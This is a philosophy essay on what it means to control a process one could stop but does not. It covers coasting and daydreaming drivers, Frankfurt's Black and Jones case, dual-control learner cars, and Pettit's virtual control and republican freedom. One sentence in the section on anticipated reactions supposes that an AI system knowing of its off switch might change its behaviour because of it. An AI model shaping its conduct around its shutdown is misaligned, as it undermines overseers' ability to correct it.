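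Posture is a harder case. Hendrickx uses passive posture as an example of mere behaviour, while Bianchi accepts that unconscious adjustments of posture can be a person's actions, because the executive system integrates information and coordinates her movements. Bianchi's most detailed case is a boxer avoiding a blow, which is not typical of everyday balancing. Still, the disagreement shows that Hendrickx's examples are not all equally secure, and that the causal control view may need neuroscience to decide some of them. Hendrickx's reply to Di Nucci and Levy is therefore safer if it relies on swallowing.

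According to Hendrickx, Sripada holds that people control what they do by continually choosing between options. A person who refrains from grabbing a treat, for example, performs a series of small mental actions. Each choice takes only a few hundred milliseconds, but Sripada thinks that these choices belong to the person and not merely to her brain, and that people often experience making them.

Not everyone thinks that such rapid decisions are active. *Mental actions*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a laboratory task in which a participant chooses which key to press. Groups of neurons representing the alternatives compete, and the decision occurs when one group reaches a threshold. The post calls crossing this threshold "paradigmatically passive", because it takes almost no time and nobody controls it. If this is right, single decisions cannot be the small acts of control from which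 Sripada builds larger ones. He might reply that the person's control lies in the whole series of decisions, or in whatever sets the threshold, but he would then need to explain what makes the series or the setting of the threshold active.

The causal control view, whatever its basic unit, handles the cases that first led philosophers to think about control. The frightened climber does not control his fingers, because no decision of his affects the trembling. A deliberate breath differs from a passive one because the person's decisions sustain it. The coasting driver was assumed to be doing nothing, but he is mentally active.

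### Attentive, daydreaming and sleeping drivers

On the causal control view, an attentive driver controls the car because she tracks its speed and keeps deciding not to change it. A sleeping driver does neither, so she does not control the car, regardless of the sense in which she "could" brake. For the same reason, people do not control their breathing while they sleep.

The daydreaming driver, whose thoughts have gone back to an argument at work, is a harder case because there are different ways of not thinking about the road. Irving (2021), in *Drifting and Directed Minds*, calls attention *guided* if the person would feel pulled back from distractions. In mind-wandering, a person's thoughts drift from topic to topic unchecked. A driver who thinks about the argument, then lunch, then a holiday in Spain is mind-wandering. If she keeps going over the argument, she is ruminating. *Mind-wandering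 is unguided attention*, an earlier statement of the theory, counts rumination as guided attention, so the ruminating driver's attention is guided, but towards the argument instead of the road.

This may affect what each driver is able to do. *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind* (2024) criticizes Irving's theory and proposes that mind-wandering is "voluntarily passive" attention. A person whose mind wanders could direct her attention, but she lets other things direct it. Ruminators seem to lack this power, according to the same paper. In one experiment, participants had to work out a rule for sorting cards, and the rule changed without warning. Ruminators were more likely to keep applying the old rule after hearing that their answers were wrong. Much of this research concerns people with depression, so it may not apply to a driver who is merely annoyed about a meeting. If it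 does, a capacity theorist could say that only the ruminating driver has lost control of the car, whereas on the causal control view neither driver controls it.

According to *Mind-Wandering*, Thomas Metzinger defines mind-wandering as thought that lacks "veto control", the capacity to suspend a thought or behaviour voluntarily. He argues that people lack this control while their minds are wandering because they are not aware that it is happening. *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind* replies that someone can stop a process without recognising it as a process of that kind. A reader thinking about coffee, for example, can go back to her book without ever classifying her thoughts as mind-wandering.

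This answer seems right about the reader, but it is less reassuring about the driver. She too can return her attention to the road whenever she chooses, but because she is thinking about coffee, nothing prompts her to do so when a dog runs out. She does not know when to redirect her attention, so the power to do so is of limited use to her, as it would be to anyone in her position.

Requiring a decision behind every glance would be too strict, though. An expert driver checks her left mirror before overtaking without specifically choosing to. *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind* still counts her attention as active, because she has chosen to attend to driving and this choice limits what she attends to. So a driver on a familiar road can be in control while giving her driving little conscious thought, as long as her attention still goes to the mirrors and the traffic.

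One widely quoted estimate is that people's minds wander for a third to a half of their waking time. If this is roughly true of drivers, the causal control view implies that many of them repeatedly lose and regain control of their cars on a single journey, with no visible change in how the cars move. This implication may be true, and easy to overlook because most lapses end before anything goes wrong, so it need not be an objection to the view.

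Irving's definition makes it harder still to explain control by what an agent actually does, because whether someone's attention is guided depends on how she *would* respond to a distraction, even if none occurs. *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind* offers a counterexample to this condition. A woman runs on a treadmill in an empty gym, watching a mildly interesting television show for ten minutes. Her mind does not wander, because there is nothing to distract her. But any distraction would draw her attention away, and she would not feel pulled back to the show, so by Irving's definition her attention is unguided.

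Suppose the same woman drives down a quiet hill at dawn and watches the road only because there is nothing else to look at. She is monitoring the car. But if a message on her phone would have taken her eyes off the road for the rest of the descent, it seems odd to say that she is fully in control just because no message came. So even if the gym case is a good objection to Irving's account of mind-wandering, his "would" may still matter for control. Control seems to depend partly on how firmly the driver's attention is fixed on the road, and that depends on what would happen if something distracted her, even if nothing does.

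### What does watching the road do to the car?

Hendrickx writes that in every case of agentially controlled action, the agent causes changes as the movement unfolds. This is clearly true of a deliberate breath, but watching the road does not change the coasting car's motion.

A defender could say that the action is the driver's driving, not the car's rolling, and that attending to the road is part of driving, so the driver does cause part of the action. This may be a good answer for a theory of action, but it doesn't explain how she controls the *car*, unless controlling a car just means driving it attentively. In that case, a watchful driver would still control the car even if its brakes had failed.

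Another answer is that the driver affects the car by deciding not to brake. People often treat omissions as causes. When plants die for lack of water, we say they died because the gardener didn't water them. Perhaps the car keeps its speed partly because the driver doesn't brake.

One problem is that other people also omit to brake. The passenger doesn't pull the handbrake, and the daydreaming driver doesn't press the pedal. If not braking is enough to make a causal contribution, the daydreamer makes one too, and the causal control view no longer distinguishes the daydreamer from the attentive driver. So the contribution has to come from the attentive driver's *decision* not to brake, which the daydreamer never makes.

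But it is hard to say what difference this decision makes to the car. If the driver had made no decision, the car would have rolled on just the same, as Zhu and Baril pointed out against Mele. If she had decided to brake, it would have slowed down. So her decision makes a difference only compared with a decision to brake, and only because the brakes work and she can press the pedal. Her decision counts as a contribution to the car's motion because she has a standing power over that motion. To that extent, the causal control view relies on the power that its defenders think is not enough.

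Perhaps holding back is a way of using a power. Steward and others describe agency as a *two-way power*, a power both to do something and to refrain from doing it, and action as the exercise of this power. If refraining is one way of exercising it, a driver who considers braking and decides against it has still used her power. *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind* treats whether agency can have such passive manifestations as a delicate question, and gives standing still and not greeting someone you recognize as possible examples. Not greeting an acquaintance does seem like something a person does, at least when she has seen him. Except in the sense that it may offend him, it is difficult to see how she does it *to* him.

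The causal control view, however, requires more than readiness to intervene. A daydreaming driver with a reliable alarm is ready, but on this view she does not control the car until the alarm sounds. Defenders of the two views disagree about whether the driver must do the monitoring herself. Capacity theorists require only that the monitoring be reliable enough to let her intervene.

Meditation teachers often ask pupils to observe each breath without changing it. Much like the attentive driver, someone who manages this attends to a process, could intervene at any moment, and keeps deciding not to. If attention and decision make the descent the driver's action, it is unclear why they don't also make the passive breaths the meditator's action.

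Hendrickx would answer that the case is impossible, since he holds that merely attending to his breathing forces him to breathe actively. Many beginning meditators find the same. But he supports this claim with his own experience, and if even a few practised meditators can watch themselves breathe passively, his breathing objection also applies to his own view. He could add that the brainstem still produces the meditator's breaths, but gravity likewise still produces the driver's descent. To treat the two cases differently, he would probably have to say that the brainstem regulates breathing while gravity regulates nothing, which is the reply Frankfurt could have given.

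### Possessing control and exercising it

Shepherd's distinction between possessing and exercising control helps separate what the two sides can agree on from what they cannot. By his measure, how much control a person possesses depends on which circumstances vary.

Shepherd calls control *narrow* if we measure it by varying only the agent's own condition and keeping her surroundings fixed. On an empty hill, the daydreamer has excellent narrow control over the descent, since she would reach the bottom whatever she was thinking about. Narrow control is therefore the wrong measure for a process that goes well by itself. To measure *wide* control, we also vary the surroundings, and here she does worse than the attentive driver, because in some cases she sees the dog too late. Shepherd also distinguishes *hot* control, which we measure when the agent has motives that interfere with her intention.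 The woman who drives at dawn might have good control until her phone buzzes and she wants to read the message.

Daydreaming therefore reduces the control a driver possesses without removing it, and the size of the reduction depends on the road. Capacity theorists and causal control theorists can both accept this. They can also agree that a waking person possesses some control over her passive breathing but exercises none.

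Shepherd regards exercising control as a straightforwardly causal matter. On his account, a person's behaviour must match her plan, lie within her normal range across suitably varied circumstances, and come about in the way that normally leads to her successes. He meant the last two conditions to exclude lucky hits such as Frankie's home run.

The attentive driver can plausibly meet them. When she gets down a hill safely, it is normally because she watches the road, compares what she sees with what she wants, and acts if necessary. On this hill she doesn't need to act, but she does the rest as usual, and her intention to arrive safely helps to explain both why she watches and why she keeps her feet still. The daydreamer arrives just as safely but skips most of this process. She is less lucky than Frankie, because most quiet descents end well, but her success still owes little to the way she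 normally achieves it.

But Shepherd's conditions concern the agent's *behaviour*. They support the claim that the attentive driver exercises control over what she does, including what she holds back from doing. His definition does not obviously settle whether she also exercises control over the car, which would have rolled the same way without her.

If "she controls the car" means that she possesses control over it, a standing power to intervene can be enough, provided that we count whatever makes the power reliable. For a fast process, that usually includes her attention. If it means that she exercises control, she has to be doing something, and the dispute is whether watching and holding back are enough when the process needs nothing from her. The breathing objection strongly supports the claim that *action* requires exercising control, but it is weaker evidence about control of a process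 outside the body, where people often want to know what would have happened if something had gone wrong. For that purpose, the daydreamer with a perfect alarm might be as good a driver as the woman who never takes her eyes off the road, though a causal control theorist would still deny that the daydreamer is in control.

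## Standing by while someone else acts

When the process that someone could stop is another person's action, either person might be the one who controls it. Frankfurt described such a pair nine years before he wrote about the coasting driver. In his example, one man acts while another stands ready to make him act.

### Black and Jones

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) set out to refute the *principle of alternate possibilities*, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have avoided it. The principle seems to explain why we excuse people who act under coercion or hypnosis. But Frankfurt observed that in such cases the same circumstance both leaves the person no alternative and makes him act. He therefore looked for cases in which a circumstance removes the alternative without making the person act.

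Frankfurt first imagined a man, Jones, who has already decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. If Jones panics, forgets his reasons and acts only from fear, he is not responsible for the act. But if he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, yet acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thought we should judge him as if nobody had threatened him. An opponent can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so he had an alternative.

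Frankfurt introduced Black to get round this reply. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make sure he decides on, and does, what Black wants. As it happens, Jones decides on it by himself, and Black does nothing. In Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, the act is killing a man named Smith.

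Frankfurt let his readers choose Black's method, whether a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, as long as they accepted that it left Jones no alternative. To explain how Black could know in time whether to intervene, he suggested that Jones's face might always twitch when Jones is about to decide one way, and never when he is about to decide the other.

Jones seems just as much to blame as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt argues that we could remove Black from the story without changing what happened or why, so Jones can hardly cite Black as an excuse. Frankfurt proposed a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise. Baril traces the "sourcehood" view of free action to Frankfurt. On this view, whether an action is free depends on where it comes from, not on what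 else could have happened.

Kadri Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, calls Frankfurt's argument a bad one, although she agrees with him that responsibility is compatible with determinism. The teaching notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describe another common reply, the "flicker of freedom": Black needs some sign that Jones is wavering, and Jones could have given or withheld that sign. This reply is weaker if the sign is a twitch, because people don't choose to twitch. Even if Jones could have hesitated for a moment, it is hard to believe that this is why he is to blame for killing Smith.

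### Does Black control the killing?

Black seems to control what Jones does by the standard Frankfurt applied to the driver, since he is ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci suggests in a footnote that, on the guidance view, Black takes part in the killing even when he does nothing, because he keeps the capacity to correct or inhibit what Jones does. If so, the killing has two agents, Jones and Black.

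The causal control view does not obviously do better. On that view, the driver controlled her descent because she paid attention and made decisions. Black also watches Jones closely and decides to leave him alone, so the view seems to imply that Black controls Jones. Black's decisions do not change how Jones moves, but that does not distinguish him from the driver, whose decisions did not change how the car moved.

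The important difference is probably that Jones, unlike gravity, adjusts his own actions. He aims, notices when Smith moves, and aims again. A capacity theorist who denies that we control passive breathing, because the brainstem already regulates it, can likewise deny that Black controls the killing, because Jones is regulating it.

This verdict seems right about Jones's act, but it does not settle who controls the outcome. Black could secure Smith's death in almost any circumstances, whatever Jones wanted. Jones would succeed if he tried to kill Smith but would fail if he tried to spare him. So Black plausibly has more control than Jones over whether Smith dies, though on Shepherd's causal account only Jones exercises any.

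Frankfurt added that we could replace Black with a machine programmed to do the same, or even with natural forces involving no will or design. Jones would have just as few alternatives, yet it would be odd to say that a natural force controlled a killing in which it played no part. John Locke gave a similar example in the seventeenth century. A man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays. He stays because of the company, although the lock makes it impossible for him to leave.

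### Does Jones still guide what he does?

If Black would block an attempt to change course, Jones may not meet the capacity theorist's conditions for control over his own act. That depends on which changes Black would block. Suppose Jones is aiming a rifle at Smith when the wind rises. He can correct his aim, since Black wants Smith dead and has no reason to stop him, but he can't put the rifle down.

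Frankfurt's account of guidance concerns adjustments that protect whatever the person is trying to do. Jones can make all of those adjustments, so he guides the shot. But Yair Levy defines an action as something the agent can intentionally stop as well as continue. By that definition Jones is not acting, which is hard to accept when he is killing someone on purpose. Steward requires only that an agent be able to refrain under some description, and Jones could presumably have fired a second later or from another window.

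Mele's demon, who would paralyse the coasting Al if Al decided to brake, resembles Black but takes away a different power. The demon would stop Al from braking for a dog, even though braking would serve Al's own aim of getting down the hill safely, whereas Black would only stop Jones from changing his aim. Frankfurt can therefore consistently say that Jones guides what he does and Al does not.

### Are Frankfurt's two doctrines consistent?

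Di Nucci thinks that Frankfurt's argument still has a problem with the case in which Black steps in. Frankfurt argues that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith because he kills him either way, for his own reasons or because Black makes him. But if Black were manipulating his brain, Jones could not prevent, adjust or inhibit his body's movements, so by Frankfurt's own account of action they would not be his actions. Black would be the killer, and blaming Jones would be like blaming a policeman's baton. In this case, then, Jones was going to spare Smith and does not kill him. Di Nucci counts that as avoiding the killing, or at least as going some way towards avoiding it. If he is right, Jones had an alternative, and the principle of alternate possibilities survives.

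*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) gives independent support for the claim that Jones would not be acting. In a case from the philosopher Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum deliberates about murdering Ms White. This strengthens his selfish reasoning enough to guarantee that he decides to do it. Pereboom thinks Plum acts, though not freely. Buckareff argues that Plum does not even decide, because the causal path to the "decision" runs through the intentions of other people who are guaranteeing the result. He contrasts the neuroscientists with a prosthetic that replaces damaged brain tissue and merely enables Plum to make up his mind. A device that guaranteed the result on its designer's behalf would undermine Plum's agency as much as the neuroscientists do.

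But Buckareff's conclusion is about Plum's decision. Plum still has to find White and kill her, and he seems to guide those movements himself. Di Nucci considers a similar reply on Frankfurt's behalf, that Black might only have to twitch Jones's brain at the moment of decision, like someone who grabs the wheel just long enough to make the car take the right exit. Di Nucci answers that Jones, who was going to spare Smith, would use his regained control to turn back. Black would then have to keep intervening, which amounts to taking over. If Black merely kept watch, he would be back in the original situation, waiting to see whether Jones wavers.

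This answer assumes that Jones's old inclination survives Black's intervention. If Black changed what Jones wanted, Jones might have no wish to turn back. Frankfurt also allowed Black to use a threat, and a bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint still guides her own hand. But people can defy threats, which is why Frankfurt introduced Black. Gentle methods tend to leave Jones an alternative, while violent ones tend to remove his guidance, so Frankfurt needs something in between, such as an irresistible desire on which Jones acts with his usual skill. This seems possible, since an addict who can't help buying heroin may still haggle over the price and count his change.

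Frankfurt could also concede that Jones would not be acting, but deny that this gives Jones an alternative worth having. Suppose Black intervenes as soon as he sees the twitch. Di Nucci points out that Black's intervention is not why Jones fails to kill Smith, since Jones would have spared him if left alone. This is true, but Jones has not yet decided anything when Black takes over, so sparing Smith is hardly something he has done. And it is unclear why the possibility that someone else might have seized control of his body should make Jones more to blame for the murder he actually commits. Frankfurt's doctrines are therefore probably consistent, though he has to choose Black's methods more carefully than he suggested.

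### The learner and her instructor

In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), John Martin Fischer argued that even people who think determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control. Here "control" seems to mean a power to do otherwise. In a 1998 book with the same main title, Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguished two kinds of control and held that responsibility requires only one.

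In their example, Sally, a learner driver, turns right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor is content with this and does nothing. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, he would have used his controls to steer the car right.

Sally has *guidance control* over the car's turn to the right. A person has guidance control when her action comes from a mechanism that is her own and moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza use "mechanism" to mean roughly the way she arrives at the action, such as ordinary deliberation. They test its responsiveness by holding the mechanism fixed and varying the reasons. For example, would Sally, deciding in the same way, have recognized a flooded road on the right as a reason not to turn? She must recognize such reasons in an intelligible pattern, and the mechanism must lead her to act on one in at least one possible circumstance.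 They leave the instructor out of the test because he is not part of the mechanism. Guidance control depends on what actually produces the movement, whereas Frankfurt's guidance depends on whether the agent stands ready to correct it.

The car would go right whatever Sally tried, so she lacks *regulative control*, the power both to bring something about and to bring about something else instead. The instructor can take the car either way, so by this definition he has regulative control over its direction. But he does not exercise guidance control over the turn, because it comes from Sally's deliberation, not his. If he had seized the wheel, he would have had both kinds of control. Control over whether Smith dies is divided between Jones and Black in much the same way.

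Most real dual-control cars have a second brake, and often a second clutch, but no second steering wheel. An instructor in such a car can interrupt the drive but can adjust it only by slowing the car or reaching across to the wheel. He can prevent Sally from going left but can't ensure that she goes right. She keeps some regulative control because she can make the car go right or, by heading left, make it stop.

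Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, use guidance control to explain why it matters whether a standby party actually intervenes. In an example they take from Pereboom, a neuroscientist has put a chip in Connie's brain. She would have to think deeply about a certain policy before voting Democratic, and if she does, he will make her choose to vote Republican. If she votes Republican without his intervention, she has guidance control over her vote and is responsible for it, but if he intervenes, she has neither guidance control nor responsibility.

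### Can an inactive intervener change what someone is capable of?

Fischer and Ravizza leave the instructor out of their test, and so assume that his presence does not affect the capacities Sally's responsibility depends on. In 2008 Neil Levy (not the Levy who defined action) challenged assumptions of this kind with a case in which the person on standby intends to help.

Jillian, a good swimmer with a pathological fear of deep water, sees a child drowning. She wrongly believes that she could overcome the fear on her own. Without her knowledge, a kindly neurosurgeon has implanted a chip in her brain, and if she decides to attempt the rescue, he will use it to dampen her panic and she will succeed. She decides not to try, and the child drowns. Jillian seems responsible for the death because she could have saved the child, but she could have done so only because the surgeon was ready to help.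 So the surgeon, though he never intervened, apparently gave her an ability she needed in order to be responsible.

In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy argues that we have no principled reason to count an inactive intervener who helps but ignore one who hinders. Black may therefore have deprived Jones of a capacity that Jones needed to be responsible. Levy thinks we overlook this because we wrongly assume that minds and their capacities lie wholly inside people's heads.

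Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna replied in 2011 that only an actual intervention can give or take away a capacity. On their view, Jillian would have gained the capacity to save the child only if the surgeon had intervened, which he never did. Levy answered in 2012 that capacities are dispositions, and that features of a person's surroundings can help constitute them even while those features are inactive.

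Levy seems to be right about this. Some pacemakers send a pulse only when the heart falters, and it is natural to say that a patient with one *can* run for a bus even on a day when it sends none. Similarly, the daydreaming driver can respond to a dog in the road because she has a reliable alarm, even while the alarm is doing nothing to her. Anyone who counts her as ready to intervene already accepts something like Levy's view.

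Cova, in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, imagines that Jillian has no surgeon but carries a potion that would suppress her phobia. He suggests that she has the *possibility* of saving the child but not yet the *ability*, because she would have to drink the potion first. One could object that the surgeon's presence likewise gives her only a possibility. His presence would still explain why she is more to blame, because with him there she omits to save the child, whereas without him she omits only to try. The distinction between possibility and ability may matter for a theory of abilities, but it would probably not matter to the parents.

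Even if Levy is right about Jillian, Jones may still be responsible. Cova and Naar point out that Frankfurt's case already depends on the idea that an inactive intervener can remove a capacity, since Black removes Jones's capacity to do otherwise. Jones's responsibility depends on which capacities Black removes. Cova and Naar distinguish capacities that a person needs to be responsible in particular circumstances, such as the capacity to save this child, from those she needs to be responsible for anything, such as the capacity to respond to reasons. The surgeon gives Jillian a capacity of the first kind. Cova adds that, at most, the surgeon keeps her phobia from masking a responsiveness to reasons that she already had.

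Levy could answer that Black does affect Jones's responsiveness to reasons. If Smith had begged for his life and moved Jones, Jones would still have killed him, because Black would have intervened. Fischer and Ravizza would say that the mechanism on which Jones acted was still responsive, because without Black's interference it would have led him to spare Smith. They and Levy would then disagree about whether responsibility depends on what the mechanism would do or on what the person would do in his actual surroundings. Testing only the mechanism assumes that we can ignore Black, which is what Levy objects to. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that their test gives the right verdict on Jones, but this will not persuade someone who doubts that verdict.

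*Ability, Frankfurt Examples, and Obligation* (Haji and Hebert 2018) distinguishes between general and specific abilities. Jones keeps the general ability to refrain from killing people, as a pianist keeps the ability to play when there is no piano nearby, but he loses the specific ability to refrain here and now. Vihvelin and others think he still has the ability that matters for the principle of alternate possibilities. *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases* (Cohen 2016) objects that this view is incompatible with cases like Jillian's, in which an intervener gives someone an ability.

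Haji and Hebert also hold that an act can be obligatory or forbidden only if the agent has the specific ability to do otherwise. It follows that Jones does nothing impermissible in killing Smith. Many people will find this harder to accept than the claim that he is to blame, and may therefore doubt that moral prohibitions require a specific ability to refrain.

### Limiting what can happen

Black can ensure that Smith dies, and the instructor can prevent a left turn, but neither is the source of what happens. Jones and Sally act for their own reasons and would have done the same without anyone standing by. This is a good reason to deny that Black controls what Jones does. Black may still bear some responsibility for the killing, since he could presumably have stopped it as easily as he could have ensured it.

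What someone on standby is responsible for depends on whether intervening would have worked. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer describes John, who sees a child struggling in the water and decides not to help. Unknown to him, the child was going to drown a second later whatever he did. Fischer is inclined to say that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for deciding not to try. Suppose, similarly, that a driving instructor decides not to brake as his student, Sally, drives towards a cyclist. If, unknown to him, his brake had failed, we could blame him for not trying to stop the car, but not for failing to stop it. If the brake was working, he shares the blame for the collision, even though Sally was driving.

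Frankfurt's case also depends on Black staying hidden. If Jones knew about him, he might kill Smith just to stop Black from interfering with his mind. Black would then be part of the reason for the killing, even though he had done nothing to Jones.

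## Unused power in social life and politics

Frankfurt invented Black to test a principle about responsibility, but social scientists and political philosophers attribute similar standby powers to real people and groups. Some economists explain people's behavior by self-interest, even though people rarely consider it. Some political philosophers hold that a slave is unfree even if his master always lets him do as he likes.

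### Self-interest in reserve

People who return a telephone call or help a friend move house aren't usually thinking about their own advantage. They call back because it would be rude not to. This is a problem for economists who explain such conduct by self-interest, and the philosopher Philip Pettit addressed it in 1995 and 2000. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Pettit (2000) considers the idea that people pursue their interests unconsciously, which he attributes to the economist Gary Becker. He finds this about as implausible as classical Freudianism, and proposes that self-interest is usually only *virtually* present.

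In his model, people mostly follow custom and habit, but certain facts act as alarm bells. A request may be unusual or resemble an earlier one that harmed the man's interests, or he may notice that people in his position generally do better than he does. He then starts to think about his own interests and usually acts on them. People differ in how much it takes to set off the alarm. So a man might help his friend every year out of friendship alone, but refuse the fourth time in a month.

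*Virtual control* is control by a factor that is inactive while things go as it requires but would correct them if they did not. Pettit's 1995 paper compares self-regard to a co-pilot who is "ready to assume control". Self-regard is also like the driver of a coasting car, since friendship moves a person as gravity moves the car.

The bells will not ring, however, unless part of the man's mind notices that the request is unusual. That part must keep track of his own interests while he thinks only of his friend, so he is more like the daydreaming driver with a reliable alarm. Pettit's evidence that the bells work is the old political wisdom that few people can resist temptation. This is better evidence that people give in to temptations they have noticed than that they reliably notice them.

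### Why a pattern occurs and why it would survive

If self-interest plays no part in the man's decision, it is not obvious what self-interest could explain. Pettit answers that we can ask why a pattern of behaviour began, why it continues, and why it is *resilient*, meaning that it would continue even if something disturbed it.

Pettit imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between posts, which it never touches because nothing disturbs it. The posts explain why a gust of wind would not have sent the ball far off course, though not why it started to roll straight or why it still does. Pettit counts this as a fact about the actual ball, and that seems right, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. In the same way, the coasting driver's readiness explains why her descent is safe.

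Slaveholders in the American South often described slaveholding in religious terms, but Pettit suggests that their economic interests may explain why emancipationists never caused more than a temporary crisis until the Civil War. An owner who began to waver would have noticed the cost of freeing his slaves.

But a pattern can be resilient without anyone controlling it. Pettit mentions Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have equal numbers of males and females. If females become scarce, parents who produce more daughters tend to have more grandchildren, and the ratio returns to one to one. Pettit also gives a political example, in which a government shortens prison sentences because criminologists have persuaded it that long ones do no good. Sooner or later someone commits an outrageous crime, the newspapers report it, the public is furious, and politicians who want to be re-elected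 promise harsher penalties. Long sentences return, even if none of these people were trying to preserve them.

### Hindriks's objections

Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, objects that self-interest seems to be active from the start in Pettit's own examples. Slaves were cheap labour, and people bought them on a market. Pettit also imagines that golf clubs spread simply because people enjoy golf, but that members would stay if fees rose because they would realize how useful the clubs are for business. Hindriks replies that people often compare fees before they join. *The Virtual Reality of the Invisible Hand* raises a related objection that Pettit's model, though helpful for interpreting economists' explanations, may not reconcile the economist's picture of the mind with the ordinary one.

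Hindriks is probably right about slavery, but Pettit can concede the point. Pettit says the worst case for his theory is one where self-interest is wholly inactive, and he considers that case unlikely. He only needs to claim that self-interest could explain resilience even in that case.

Hindriks also argues that Pettit's theory allows only one motive to explain each action. A man who is tempted to cheat might hold back partly from fear of disapproval and partly from guilt, when neither would have been enough alone. And if a rule motivates people more strongly than obedience requires, it explains both why they obey now and why they would keep obeying under pressure. Similarly, a heavy ball's momentum keeps it rolling straight and also helps it withstand gusts, so the posts beside its path explain only the remaining resilience. Pettit therefore can't assign persistence to one kind of motive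 and resilience to another, but a standby cause may still explain something.

Another objection matters more for control. Pettit's images all describe something returning to its course, but self-interest often leads people to break rules, and Hindriks thinks Pettit needs to explain when it does. A natural answer is that self-interest protects a person's own advantage, and protects a custom only while following it benefits that person. If hired labour had become much cheaper than slavery, the same alarm bells would have led owners to give slavery up. Self-interest might therefore control whether an owner profits without controlling whether slavery continues.

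Virtual control seems to differ from a backup because a controller has a standard that the result must meet, while a backup only provides the same result from another source. A hospital's emergency generator, for example, takes over when the mains supply fails, but nobody would say that it controls the lights on an ordinary day. One can test for control by imagining a different standard. If the posts curved to the left, the ball would run into them and follow the curve. If the man became more selfish, he would refuse requests that he now grants. But changing the idle generator's settings would not affect the lights until the mains failed.

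By this test, the posts and the man's self-interest are more than backups, because what happens depends on what they would allow. On Shepherd's causal account, however, self-interest *exercises* no control on a day when no alarm rings. Self-interest is also not an agent, so if anyone controls the man's conduct, it is the man, and Pettit's model is better read as describing how he does it.

### The kindly master

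Pettit is best known for republicanism, a political theory that also depends on unused power. Republicans understand freedom as *non-domination*. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define a person as free to choose whether to do something to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in her choice. People interfere when, for example, they remove one of her options, penalize her for taking it, threaten to do so, or deceive her about it.

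The argument for this definition starts with a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he wants. If freedom were just the absence of interference, this slave would be as free as anyone else, which most people find hard to accept. Republicans say he is unfree because he acts only with his master's permission, which his master could withdraw. They conclude that a power to interfere at will makes the people subject to it unfree, even if its holder never uses it and however unlikely he is to do so.

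In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the modern example of an employer who could sack a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. When she does speak, Pettit writes, "it is the employer's will that is going to be ultimately in charge".

Saying that an employer controls a speech his employee gives goes further than saying that she is unfree. Suppose he is asleep at home while she gives it. She chooses the subject and the words, and he will never ask about them. He can decide whether she keeps her job, but it is odd to say that he controls the speech.

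Domination, as Pettit defines it, requires the powerful person to know about his power, but he need not watch the other person or be disposed to step in. A master who has resolved never to interfere is like the driver who could brake but never would. Republicans have good reason to ignore his resolution, because a slave needs protection in case his master abandons it. Who controls the slave's afternoon is a different question. If this master, as he actually is, would let the slave either fish or stay at home, the choice seems to be the slave's. The example is therefore good evidence that an unused power can make someone unfree, but weaker evidence that it gives its holder control over what the other person does.

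Interference without domination is possible too. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only a day after being asked. If the friend refuses to hand it over at once, the refusal restricts the drinker's choice, but on terms the drinker set.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, to whom Pettit is replying, thinks the main trouble with slavery is that one person ranks below another, rather than that one is exposed to another's power. He thinks greater power makes someone else inferior only if it registers with the people involved, for instance because the stronger person uses or endorses it, or the weaker one submits. Pettit disagrees. A woman might learn, years later, that somebody had the power to interfere in her most important choices. Pettit thinks she would see that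 she had not been fully free, although she had felt no fear and deferred to nobody.

### Adapting to a power that nobody uses

Most slaves know who owns them, so they flatter the master, avoid subjects that annoy him, and give up plans he might dislike before he hears of them. His power changes what they do even if he never punishes anyone.

In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the *rule of anticipated reactions*, by which people adjust their actions to the response they expect from others. For example, a minister who expects parliament to reject a bill does not introduce it. Parliament has influenced the minister without voting, so a researcher who counted defeated bills would miss that influence. Similarly, a learned AI system that had information about its off switch might behave differently because of the switch, even if nobody ever pressed it.

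This mechanism differs from virtual control because parliament's power changes what the minister does, through her beliefs about it. The coasting driver's readiness to intervene makes no difference to the car while the descent goes well. A causal control theorist can accept that parliament's power influences the minister, but may hesitate to call this control because the members of parliament need not do anything at the time.

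The minister changes her conduct because of what she believes, so the power she believes in may not exist. A dummy security camera deters shoplifters as long as they think it works. Pettit quotes Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power", but power that rests only on reputation is fragile, because a few thieves who steal anyway may be enough to end it. Conversely, a working camera that is well hidden can identify thieves but deters nobody.

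People may also be wrong about what the powerful want. If a slave stops singing because he mistakenly thinks his master hates music, the master's power helps explain the silence. But the master would have preferred the singing, so he has influenced the slave without getting his way. Anticipation gives a power-holder something like control only if people know fairly accurately what would make him step in.

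### Police patrols and fire alarms

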